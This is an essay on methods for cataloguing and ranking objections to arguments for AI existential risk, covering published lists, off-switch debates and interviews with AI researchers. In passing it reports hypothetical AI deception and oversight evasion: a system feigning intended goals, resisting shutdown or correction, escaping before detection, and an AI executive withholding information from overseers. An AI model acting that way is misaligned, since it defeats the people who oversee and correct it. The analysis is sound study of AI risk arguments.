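# How to catalogue and rank objections to arguments for AI risk

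## What a catalogue of objections is for

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or leave people with little influence over the long-run future. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have published arguments that the risk is real, and critics have replied with hundreds of objections. Some critics doubt that machines will have goals of their own, some doubt that intelligence brings power, and some point out that people can switch computers off. Many of the objections are the same point in different words, and the people who list them seldom explain how they found them.

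A catalogue of objections matches each objection to the part of the argument it would weaken and ranks the objections by importance. An objection here is a reason someone gives for rejecting a premise, an inference or the conclusion.

### The core argument

Objections need a fixed target. The core argument is the set of numbered premises, with their conclusion, to which a cataloguer attaches them. A compact one opens AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI. The group calls it the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". An agent is a system that pursues goals on its own, and a non-aligned agent has goals that conflict with human ones. In paraphrase:

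1. People will build AI systems that are agents.
2. People will not find out how to give such systems goals that fit with human welfare and values.
3. The systems that people build or select will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. Therefore AI systems will mostly control the future, and will steer it against human welfare or values in the long run.

Each step has drawn at least one serious objection. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), questioned what pursuing a goal means in step 1. The most dangerous agents would be utility maximisers, systems that always do whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, because almost any such measure gives them a reason to take control of resources. Many useful systems could be much less goal-directed. A household robot running on an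 enormous set of if-then rules, for example, might keep a house tidy without ever searching for new ways to do it. If maximisers tend to do damage their owners didn't ask for, buyers also have a reason to prefer less goal-directed systems.

Step 2 looks weaker if a wide range of goals would be acceptable. People already differ in what they value, so Grace argued that a future controlled by an AI system whose goals fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. Modern systems also learn from examples, and image generators almost never leave the nose off a face. Grace suspected that the fear of leaving out some vital part of human values dates from a time when researchers expected to write those values down by hand. But Grace also noted that this objection would fail if training produced a system that understood its situation and pretended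 to have the intended goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

On step 3, Grace argued that human power comes mostly from knowledge that people share and accumulate, and rather little from individual brains. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a society. But Grace thought AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, in which case the objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

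The objection to step 4 comes from AI Impacts. Corporations also pursue goals and are more competent than any single person, so the same reasoning seems to make them an existential risk too. Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why corporations are not such a risk. This objection gives grounds for thinking that the argument has a faulty step, but doesn't identify which one.

Whether an objection succeeds depends on how the argument is worded. In June 2024, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* had a version about "competent malign agents", in which the goals of AI systems "may tend to be bad" and the conclusion was only that there is "some chance" of a bad future. It also listed a different counterargument, that people with very different goals, some of them bad, already manage to coordinate. Showing that an AI-controlled future is unlikely refutes the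 four steps above but does little to refute the June version.

A fuller statement, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, last edited in September 2024, adds the assumptions that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action to reduce the risk. It also lists seven counterarguments, and AI Impacts itself calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight". A catalogue has to say which version it uses and give the date. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which argues the other side, likewise tells readers that its replies address only AI Impacts' summaries, not the longer works behind them.

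Objections can also become outdated. Grace gave each one a sketch of how the world might look if it were correct. In one sketch for step 1, most demand goes to systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. By July 2026, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu was describing companies that deploy "agentic" systems capable of independent action (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The spread of agents does not count against another of Grace's sketches, in which AI systems direct traffic or work to make a supermarket chain profitable, with no perceptible urge to remake the universe.

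### Rebutting and undercutting

Philosophers who study reasoning that new information can overturn distinguish rebutting objections from undercutting ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the distinction to John Pollock. If P is a reason to believe Q, a rebutting objection is a reason to believe that Q is false, and an undercutting objection is a reason to doubt that P supports Q in the case at hand.

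A visitor sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the decorator mentions having painted it white, that rebuts the conclusion. If the visitor instead learns that the room has red lighting, that undercuts the inference, because the wall may well be red but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

Each premise in the core argument rests on further reasons, so both kinds of objection can arise at every step. One reason for step 2 is that nobody can write down a description of human goals. A critic who replies that developers train systems on examples, and so need no written description, has undercut that reason. To rebut step 2, the critic would have to show that training produces systems with acceptable goals, which is much harder. Many of the objections that AI Impacts and Grace list are undercutting ones, as phrases like "it is unclear that" and "it is not clear"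 show. Grace called them gaps and thought that some could probably be filled.

Whether an objection undercuts or rebuts affects how far it should move a reader if it succeeds. Suppose a reader gave step 2 a probability of 30 per cent, then went up to 70 after hearing the point about written descriptions. If an objection completely undercuts that point, the reader should return to 30, while a strong rebuttal of step 2 could bring the figure close to zero. The defender can answer an undercutting objection by repairing the inference or finding a new reason for the premise, but needs outweighing evidence to answer a rebuttal. If a cataloguer files both kinds of objection under "step 2 is wrong", readers can't tell which kind they are dealing with.

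### "We can always turn it off"

People who meet the core argument for the first time often reply that someone could just unplug the machine. By 2026 politicians were saying it too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quoted President Trump's version, that we "always have something to stop them", and answered that there is "no single plug to pull", because powerful systems run across many computers. Companies can switch off individual servers, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

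Much depends on the word "always". In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Lieu's office said that no such requirement existed. Congress had still not passed the bill in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress.

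The objection "we can always turn it off" is hard to classify. It fits most naturally under step 3, but it can be read in two ways. If it means that people will keep the upper hand because they control the electricity, it rebuts the step. If it means only that competence does not turn into power while someone else can cut the electricity, it undercuts the inference within the step and leaves open who ends up in charge. The choice of core argument also matters, because AI Impacts' fuller version assumes that nobody takes special action against the risk. A kill switch installed out of fear of catastrophe is special action, so pointing to one does not contradict that version, whereas pointing to a data centre's ordinary power supply does.

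### Four tasks

Building a catalogue involves collecting objections, coding them, merging the duplicates and ranking what remains. The order matters because each step uses the output of the one before.

Collecting objections means choosing sources by a rule that someone else could follow, and continuing until saturation, when further sources yield few or no new objections. Grace did not attempt this, and described the 2022 list as arguments "that occur to me, not an exhaustive literature review". Such a list can be excellent on substance, but it can't show how common an objection is or what is missing, and later tasks can't repair an omission. AI Impacts printed three selected counterarguments beside the four-step argument and seven beside the fuller one. Neither set includes the off-switch objection, although a president has voiced it and two members of Congress have drafted a bill about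 an off switch.

Coding means giving each passage a label, or code, that records which objection it makes, following written rules called a codebook. Without these rules, the cataloguer's sense of what counts will change over hundreds of passages. Trump's remark could go under "shutdown is technically possible" or "people will stay more powerful than machines", and a strict coder might call it a promise rather than an objection. The usual check is to have two people code the same passages separately and measure how far they agree, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

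Duplicates then have to be merged under a single wording, the canonical objection, with every variant filed under it. Deciding which entries are duplicates can be difficult. AI Impacts had this problem with its own ten arguments, and warned in a footnote that a "line of reasoning" is vague and that different people may regard different entries as equivalent. Too little merging distorts the counts. If sixty people raise the off-switch objection in six phrasings, ten people to each, and the phrasings are counted separately, an objection that fifteen people raise in identical words will appear more common.

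Merging too many objections hides real questions. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* separates whether people could shut down an AI from whether they would. Its example is the OpenAI board, which was able to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back under pressure. The essay predicts similar obstacles to shutting down a misbehaving AI system: nobody in control will want to do it, doing it will anger everyone around them, and they will put off the decision for as long as possible.

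An essay in the magazine Noema raises a third possibility, that any path to extinction passes a number of checkpoints, warning signs that would show when the danger had become pressing. This objection is about noticing the danger in time, and an off switch is of little use to people who haven't noticed it. A practical test for merging two objections is whether one reply would answer both. "There is no single plug" answers someone who thinks shutdown is easy, but it doesn't address a board that loses its nerve or whether the warning signs will appear. By that test, these are three canonical objections, with a note that they depend on one another.

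An unranked catalogue isn't neutral, because readers will tend to assume that the first objection listed matters most. If there are hundreds of entries, nobody will answer or investigate them all, so without a ranking people will choose among them out of habit or in response to whichever critic was loudest recently.

### Three purposes, three orders

The right order for the objections depends on what the catalogue is for. A speaker preparing to answer an audience should rank objections by how many people in that audience hold them, and perhaps by how firmly. The quality of an objection hardly matters here. If half of a congressional committee believes that a data centre can be shut down by pulling one plug, the speaker should answer that objection early, even if it is weak.

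Someone testing whether the core argument is sound should care about quite different things: how likely an objection is to be right, and how much of the argument would survive if it were. The three premises must all hold, so their probabilities multiply. With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, each conditional on the premises before it, the product is 0.27. An objection that takes the first premise from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the product to 0.24, and one that takes the second from 0.5 to 0.25 halves it. The second objection deserves the higher place even if only one person has ever thought of it. (The product measures the support that this one argument gives. AI could still turn out badly in some way the argument doesn't cover.)

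Research priorities call for another ranking, by value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a belief, weighed against the effort of finding out. More work on an objection is wasted if the objection is already settled, however important it is. AI Impacts calls it an open question how much "headroom" there is above human performance in the tasks that matter for power. There is none in noughts and crosses, since a careful person already plays perfectly, but nobody knows how much there is in persuasion or military planning. The answer bears directly on step 3, so headroom is a good candidate for study, though few members of the public are likely to bring it up. The off-switch objection also ranks high once it is reworded as the question of whether a shutdown mechanism would work against a system that tries to evade it.

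Popularity helps a speaker decide which objections to prepare for, but it is not a reliable guide to which objections are sound. If a person raises a given objection with probability *a* when it is sound and *b* when it is not, each person who independently raises it multiplies the odds that it is sound by *a*/*b*, and each person who stays silent shifts the odds the other way. If people are equally likely to raise the objection whether or not it is sound, the ratio is 1 and the number of objectors is no evidence either way. With a ratio of 1.2, ten independent objectors multiply the odds by about six, but if nine of them took the objection from the first, the multiplier is only 1.2. For a tempting mistake, the ratio is below 1, so each additional independent objector is slight evidence against the objection. A count of objectors therefore supports an objection only if they are better than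 chance at telling good objections from bad and did not all get it from the same source.

Neither assumption can be taken for granted, even with experts. The last of AI Impacts' ten arguments is based on expert opinion. The median members of several informed groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4 and 5 per cent. The counterargument listed with it is that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown it for speculative events more than five years away. Counting expert objectors has the same problem. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by something like a Gallup poll, though he was objecting more narrowly to taking the meanings of "machine" and "think" from common usage.

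A poll can also seem to support an objection while measuring something else. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This measures what voters want, and a voter who was sure that "we can always turn it off" would have little reason to ask for a law.

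## Published lists of objections to AI risk

Four published catalogues are much longer than the handful of counterarguments that AI Impacts printed beside its own argument. People who accept something like the core argument compiled at least three of them. None of the four begins by describing a repeatable search.

### How the compilers worked

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) divided objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Its diagram lists 35 objections and a catch-all entry for "other arguments". Thirteen of the objections are technical, including "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expanded four earlier lists, one each by Turing, the researchers Seth Baum and Stuart Russell, and the web developer Maciej Ceglowski. He called the result comprehensive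 and said it covered the most common arguments, but he gave no search terms or counts when he introduced it.

Objections borrowed from older lists may not contradict the argument for AI risk. Turing listed objections to the idea that machines can think. "AI Can't be Conscious" resembles one of them, but it doesn't contradict any step of the core argument unless a system has to be conscious to pursue a goal.

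*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which is much longer than the 2021 survey with the same main title, sorts objections by "type of mistaken thinking", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". It draws on interviews, newspaper articles and web pages as well as academic papers, and its introduction gives no rule for choosing among them. It is written in running prose, so the objections are not easy to count. The section on time alone includes the claims that superintelligence is centuries away, that it will arrive gradually, that nobody can plan for such an uncertain future, and that worrying about it now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A few sentences come almost word for word from the 2021 survey, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is complete.

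*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, arranges its objections as a tree. The five top-level positions have invented names:

- "Fizzlers" think that artificial superintelligence is not going to happen.
- "How-skeptics" think that it couldn't take over or destroy the world.
- "Why-skeptics" think that it wouldn't want to.
- "Solvabilists" think that people will remove the danger in time.
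- "Anthropociders" think that a takeover would be a good thing.

The second level has 19 positions, most of which divide again. The compiler disclaimed any expertise, called the list non-comprehensive and named an earlier list as partial inspiration. The list has no search rule, but it has a clear inclusion rule, which the other three catalogues lack. Each position must be enough by itself to refute the worry about existential risk, even if the rest of the usual case is granted.

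The largest of the four catalogues is the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The communications team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, assembled the supplement as a set of questions and answers. yams (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Call for Translators*, expected it to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words. The questions follow the book's chapters. Chapter 6 has seven, chapter 11 has eleven and chapter 13 has fourteen, or 32 in total. Some of these, such as "Is the situation hopeless?", are not objections.

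MIRI collected many of its items from objections it had heard. Its *Resources for Chapter 5* promises replies to a "long list of hopes and copes" gathered this way, and *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* begins its answer with "One hope we've heard". *Resources for Introduction* also invites readers to submit a question if they find something important missing. A submission form can collect objections that the compilers never thought of, but only from people who have already found the website.

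The supplement also deliberately omits some questions because the book answers them. The chapter 5 page lists five of these, and MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists four more. One of the four is how an AI can threaten people when it is "stuck inside a computer", but the supplement still includes "How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?" under chapter 6, which looks like the same question.

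### When two statements are one objection

The off-switch objection recurs across these lists in different words. Yampolskiy's list has "We can Always just Turn it Off", MIRI's supplement has "Can we just pull the plug?", and the LessWrong tree includes a position in which people fit off-buttons to every AI system. When the lists are pooled, the merging rule determines whether these count as one objection or three.

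Merging only statements with the same wording keeps those three apart, and it can also join unrelated statements. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asked governments and AI laboratories to install an "off-switch" so that they could halt AI development if they ever decided to. MIRI's *Can a technology really be stopped?* suggests that kill-switches in AI chips could help "on the margin". MIRI recommends these precautions because it believes the core argument, but a cataloguer who sorted by vocabulary would file them with the objection that MIRI is trying to answer.

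Merging every statement that denies the same premise makes the opposite mistake. Some people rely on the off switch, some would keep the AI in a sealed environment (a "box" or "sandbox"), and some think that a machine without a body can't hurt anyone. All of them deny step 3 of the core argument, that highly competent systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. But MIRI answers them differently, and someone could accept one answer and reject another. Its short reply about the off switch is that a smart AI escapes before anyone knows there is a problem. Its short reply about the box is "They won't", which is a prediction about what developers will do.

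A better rule merges two statements only if they deny the same premise for the same reason. Applied to the off switch and its relatives, it gives four canonical objections:

| Canonical objection | Step denied | Yampolskiy | *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can switch the AI off | 3 | "We can Always just Turn it Off" | Off-buttons in all AI | "Can we just pull the plug?" |
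| People can seal the AI off from the world | 3 | no entry | "Sandboxing" all AI | "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" |
| The AI has no physical means of doing harm | 3 | "AI doesn't have a Body" | A body is necessary for getting power | "How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?" |
| People can correct the AI's goals later | 2 | "We Can Reprogram AIs" | The AI will let people reprogram it | Would a smart AI let its developer change its goals? |

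This table contains eleven objections under the same-wording rule and two under the same-premise rule. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's scheme groups objections differently from both rules. They put the hope that people can "correct the system online", meaning while it is running, under "Crux of Time Illusion", along with the claim that superintelligence is centuries away.

The same-reason rule is also hard to apply, because people often give no reason. A coder who reads "just turn it off" in a comment thread can't tell whether the writer trusts the hardware to work, the operators to stay alert or the machine to comply, and should record that the reason is missing instead of guessing. Other people give two reasons. *Stop AI now*, a LessWrong post, lists "It's stuck in a computer, we can just unplug the computer" among arguments that may seem stronger than they are. That sentence contains the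 first and third objections in the table, so it needs two codes.

Compilers can also change an objection by rewording it. The off-button position in the tree requires that people fit off buttons to all AI, that no AI circumvents them, that someone detects the danger in time, and that the shutdown then works. Few people who say "we can always turn it off" have committed to all four claims. The position is worded this strongly because the tree includes only objections that would refute the whole worry by themselves. But the stronger claim is easier to attack, so a cataloguer should keep some original quotations beside each canonical wording.

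Some reasons support objections to more than one premise. Switching an AI off and reprogramming it belong to different steps, but both plans fail if the AI resists. MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (corrigibility means willingness to accept correction) answers "No, not by default" to the question of whether a smart AI would let its developers change its goals. The table lists the two plans separately, so it needs a cross-reference between them.

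Some entries look like duplicates but probably aren't. The supplement includes the questions "Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?" (chapter 11) and "Will there be warning shots?" (chapter 13). MIRI replies to the first that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do with them, and to the second that there may be warning shots, but people must prepare now if they want to make use of them. The first question reflects a hope that engineers will fix the AI, and the second a hope that a scare will change what societies do. Pointing out that engineers don't know how to fix the AI doesn't answer someone who expects governments to stop the work altogether.

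Online question lists can merge similar questions by linking them to the same answer. *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects questions for Stampy, an online collection of questions and answers about AI safety. The thread encourages people who reply to link to the "relevant canonical answer" if Stampy already has one. Anyone who adds such a link is judging that an existing answer is adequate, which is close to applying the test of whether one reply answers both objections.

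Software can do some of this work when there are thousands of statements. In key point analysis, a technique developed by researchers at IBM, a language model compares each statement with a list of short claims, called key points, and scores how well they match. The program assigns each statement to the key point with the highest score, if that score is above a threshold, and counts the statements under each key point. A low threshold will probably merge objections about keeping an AI in a box with objections about an off switch, while a high one may separate "pull the plug" from "turn it off". The technique is good at spotting paraphrases, but it can't recover a reason that the writer never gave. It is probably best to have the program propose groups and people check whether the statements in each group share a reason.

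### "Safety by default"

*List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a wiki page with 13 arguments of its own, criticizes Yampolskiy's survey for merging far too few arguments. It says that many of them are very similar and that most fit under "safety by default". On this view, AI will be more or less aligned with human interests without special effort, perhaps because engineers make it safe as a matter of course, as they do with bridges, or because alignment is easy. The page also puts under this heading the claim that human-level AI is impossible, the feeling that an AI takeover sounds like science fiction, and quick fixes such as the box.

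Yampolskiy's 35 entries only partly support the complaint. Read generously, 11 of the 13 technical objections fit under safety by default. The exceptions are "Self-Improvement is Impossible", which belongs with the wiki page's separate argument about slow growth, and the objection about consciousness, which has no obvious place. "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" and "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" also fit, which brings the total to 13, more than a third of the list but well short of most. The other 22 include "Let the Smarter Beings Win", whose supporters may expect no safety at all, and "Something Else is More Important", whose supporters can believe AI is quite dangerous.

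Safety by default is also too broad to be a canonical objection. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible denies step 3, while someone who thinks alignment is easy denies step 2, and no single reply could answer both. They share only the conclusion that AI will be safe, which nearly every objection to the core argument supports to some extent. The same difficulty arises with opportunity cost, the wiki page's argument that some other problem is more pressing, because everyone who rejects AI safety work, for whatever reason, thinks something else deserves the effort more. To keep it distinct from the other arguments, the page's compiler reserved it for people who think AI safety matters at least somewhat.

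MIRI treats these objections separately. Its *Resources for Chapter 4* covers questions related to "Why isn't it easy to make AIs nice?", and MIRI addresses pulling the plug two chapters later. "Safety by default" is a useful heading for several canonical objections, as long as it isn't counted as an objection itself.

### Sceptics with several small doubts

The compiler of the LessWrong tree pointed out a drawback of its inclusion rule. Weaker versions of the positions can combine into a case against worrying even if none would be enough alone. In one of the compiler's examples, a sceptic believes that superintelligence is fairly far away and that people could remove the danger fairly quickly. If superintelligence is 40 years away and the solution takes 25, the sceptic has a reason to relax. But 40 years would not be reassuring if the solution took 60, and a 25-year solution would not be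 reassuring if superintelligence arrived in 10. The tree puts distance and solutions on separate branches, but this sceptic's view depends on how the two times compare.

A further problem is that a sceptic can reject every position in the tree and still think that catastrophe is unlikely. For example, a sceptic might give each of the first four top-level positions a 30 per cent chance of being true, and so think that each is probably false. (This leaves out "Anthropociders", which is a moral judgement.) If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are false is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Refuting one of the four completely would raise that chance only to 34 per cent.

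The result depends on the assumption that the four doubts are independent. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because they come from one suspicion that intelligence is overrated, the chance that all are false is 70 per cent, and a single good reply might answer all four. A cataloguer therefore needs to know which doubts a person holds, how strongly, and whether they have a common source, which a tree that gives each sceptic one branch can't record.

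The compiler thought that many sceptics nevertheless hold their views because of a clear position on a single question, but some certainly don't. The tree comes with figures from a British poll that asked people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent for their reasons. Of these, 61 per cent said that civilisation would be destroyed first, 34 per cent that AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity and 35 per cent that it wouldn't want to. These shares add up to 130 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of the group must have given more than one reason.

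### Objections sorted as mistakes

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy use words like "illusion" in their survey's headings, so readers see the verdict before the objection. They took this approach partly because they hoped that classifying doubts would help them find the root causes and answer the critics. In the earlier survey, Yampolskiy compared AI risk with climate change, where denial had delayed action by governments, and feared that misplaced scepticism would keep resources from safety work. He also pointed to conflicts of interest, comparing tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, with the AI industry, where many people have careers and stock options that depend on unobstructed development. He quoted critics calling the concern "technopanic", "luddite" and worse.

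All this is a reason to answer objections promptly and to ask who benefits from them, but it doesn't make any objection wrong. An engineer with stock options can still have a sound argument. Yampolskiy conceded that the evidence of risk is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because nobody can test systems that don't exist yet. He therefore thought "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about future systems, and reserved "pure denialism" for people who deny the risk from existing ones. That concession is hard to reconcile with sorting doubts about superintelligence by type of mistake.

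One argument shows how lists can mishandle an objection. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, said that doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of "if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe. This is the familiar point that the probabilities of the premises multiply. In his 2021 survey, Yampolskiy quoted it to illustrate a kind of person, the professional sceptic. The 2023 survey lists it under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", where Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call it incorrect because AI already does harm and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. If they are right, some steps in the sequence may be more likely, but a defender of the argument for AI risk still has to say how likely the whole sequence is. A better answer could start from Yampolskiy's claim in the 2021 survey that a great many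 separate pathways lead to dangerous AI, because the failure of one would then leave the others open.

Yampolskiy also treated expert opinion unevenly. He listed "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among his "biased objections" and discounted many sceptical AI researchers because they don't specialise in safety. Yet he supported his own claim of a broad consensus with open letters signed by thousands of "leading practitioners". Either kind of evidence might be weak, but a neutral catalogue would apply the same standard to both.

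MIRI has an openly persuasive purpose. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its recent work as "raising an alarm" and listed the supplement among the year's efforts. Most questions in the supplement's chapter lists have a short answer printed beneath them, often "No", and the word "just" in "Can we just pull the plug?" makes the questioner sound a little naive. But advocates are well placed to collect objections, because they hear them from many audiences and lose arguments if they haven't prepared for a popular one. MIRI's list is probably the most useful of the four for a speaker who wants to know what people will ask. It is less suited to testing whether the core argument is sound, because the same people worded the objections and wrote the replies.

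Outsiders have produced much shorter lists. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and reduced the dispute to three questions. *IABIED Book Review* (the letters are the initials of the book's title) set out to evaluate the main counterarguments. The reviewer was dissatisfied with many earlier reviews, particularly those by journalists who relied on straw men and personal attacks, and wanted one by somebody who knew the field well enough to avoid beginners' mistakes. That standard is reasonable for judging an argument, but a catalogue for speakers should still include beginners' mistakes that many people make.

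The simplest remedy is to put the objection and the verdict in separate columns and date the verdict. Researchers who classify climate-contrarian claims record each claim without judging whether it is true, and some philosophers sort objections to AI risk by the premise they deny. Both systems can keep an objection that turns out to be right, whereas a catalogue of mistakes would have to remove it.

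### A position that is hard to file

One way to test whether a catalogue is complete is to check whether it has a place for a serious position its compilers hadn't seen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow. They also want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

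Kapoor and colleagues' objection fits only the catch-all entry in Yampolskiy's list. The nearest specific entry is "Soft Takeoff is more likely and so we will have Time to Prepare", but Yampolskiy defined takeoff as the speed at which AI reaches superintelligent capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about the speed at which capabilities change the world, and they could be right even if capabilities advanced suddenly. "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" doesn't fit either, because they call for reform, which is different from predicting that reform will succeed.

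The 2023 survey's section on time covers people who are confident that society will adapt as it has before and see no need to worry now. Kapoor and colleagues expect adaptation to be slow, but they draw the opposite conclusion and urge reform. A cataloguer could put them under "Crux of Time Illusion" only by ignoring half of what they recommend. The same difficulty arises with "Won't we just muddle through, like always?" in Chapter 11 of MIRI's supplement, since anyone who trusts society to muddle through has little reason to urge reform.

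The LessWrong tree includes only positions that would refute the worry on their own. That rule excludes this position, because people who ask for better defences against AI risks haven't claimed to refute the worry. Parts of the position resemble several branches. One branch is that many competing AI systems will keep working within the existing economy and laws, and another is that science needs extensive physical resources, but neither is about how slow organisations are.

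Cataloguing the position properly requires splitting it into three parts. The claim about pace undercuts step 3, because institutions may be slow to give power even to a highly competent system. This claim needs a new canonical objection. The doubt about whether automated research leads to superintelligence also belongs under step 3, as a reason to expect less competence. The call for resilience should be filed separately from both, because it proposes special action against the risk, and AI Impacts' fuller version of the argument assumes that nobody takes any.

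## Interviews with 97 AI researchers

The four lists draw mostly on objections their compilers had already met. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, collected objections by putting arguments for AI risk to AI researchers. Gates interviewed 97 of them over Zoom in February and early March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so a cataloguer has to treat the answers as a historical record.

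### Who took part

*analyze transcripts*, the project's statistical report, describes 92 of the 97 researchers as selected from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML 2021, two major machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates interviewed 86 conference authors for an academic study and, for a second study, 11 people who agreed from the start to let Gates share anonymised transcripts. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, six of the 11 also came from the conferences. Gates picked the other five, who had thought unusually hard about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), as particularly useful to talk to about safety.

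The project's web page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly selected, but although the invitations were random, the people who accepted them selected themselves. On LessWrong, Gates recalled that the response rate among conference authors was usually below 5 per cent, which would mean roughly 1,800 invitations or more for 92 interviews. Gates thought this had biased the sample towards sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee. Nobody knows which objections the others would have raised. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so people with strong views about catastrophe had no special reason to accept or refuse.

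The sample was young and mostly academic. It included 38 PhD students and three full professors. Of the 97 researchers, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and four worked in China. An objection common in this group might be rare among economists or civil servants, who would have different concerns.

### The two arguments and the replies

Gates first asked whether people would ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely described as AI with the cognitive abilities to do any current human job, including a chief executive's. Gates then presented two arguments. One, the alignment argument, is that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. In Gates's example, someone tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, but nobody knows how to translate such wishes into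 mathematics. This argument supports step 2 of the core argument, that people will not find out how to give AI systems acceptable goals.

The second argument concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something because it helps with almost any goal. A system pursuing a goal will do worse if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In Gates's example, an AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and gets it by leaving information out of a one-page memo. This argument belongs under step 3 because it explains why a competent system would try to gain power.

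*analyze transcripts* lists five common objections to the alignment argument:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which limits how bad the AI version can be.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Nobody will design an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't need to be perfect.

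People who raise the second or fifth objection can accept that systems will fail to do what their designers intend and deny only that this is dangerous, while people who raise the fourth deny that systems will fail in this way. Gates's question joined the two claims with "and", so the tag "invalid" covers people who disagreed with different claims.

Another problem with the first objection is that the report describes its tag as "very heterogeneous". Like "safety by default", it needs splitting, because someone who expects companies to fix alignment when customers demand it has a different reason from someone who expects better models to understand instructions better.

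The most common objections to the instrumental argument were that nobody would design an AGI's loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) in a way that created such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would provide oversight. Gates (2022) described several others in a talk at Stanford that June. Some researchers said that people could physically stop the AI. This is the off-switch objection again, but these researchers raised it after hearing an argument about why a system might resist being switched off. A cataloguer should record that, because an objection that people keep after hearing the usual reply deserves more attention than one they drop at once.

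Gates answered many of these objections during the interviews. Gates responded to the point about human misalignment by saying that most people have far less power than a very advanced AI would, and that people share a biology and often similar cultures, while an AI's values could be much stranger. Gates responded to the suggestion that developers not tell an AI it can be shut down by saying that a system acting in the real world would find out. These exchanges probably made the objections clearer, but they also mean the transcripts record researchers debating one well-prepared opponent.

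### Objections that have dated

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen. Among those who never changed their minds, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Others said that creativity was special to humans, that an AI would need a body, that a new paradigm would have to replace deep learning, or that researchers would first have to understand the brain.

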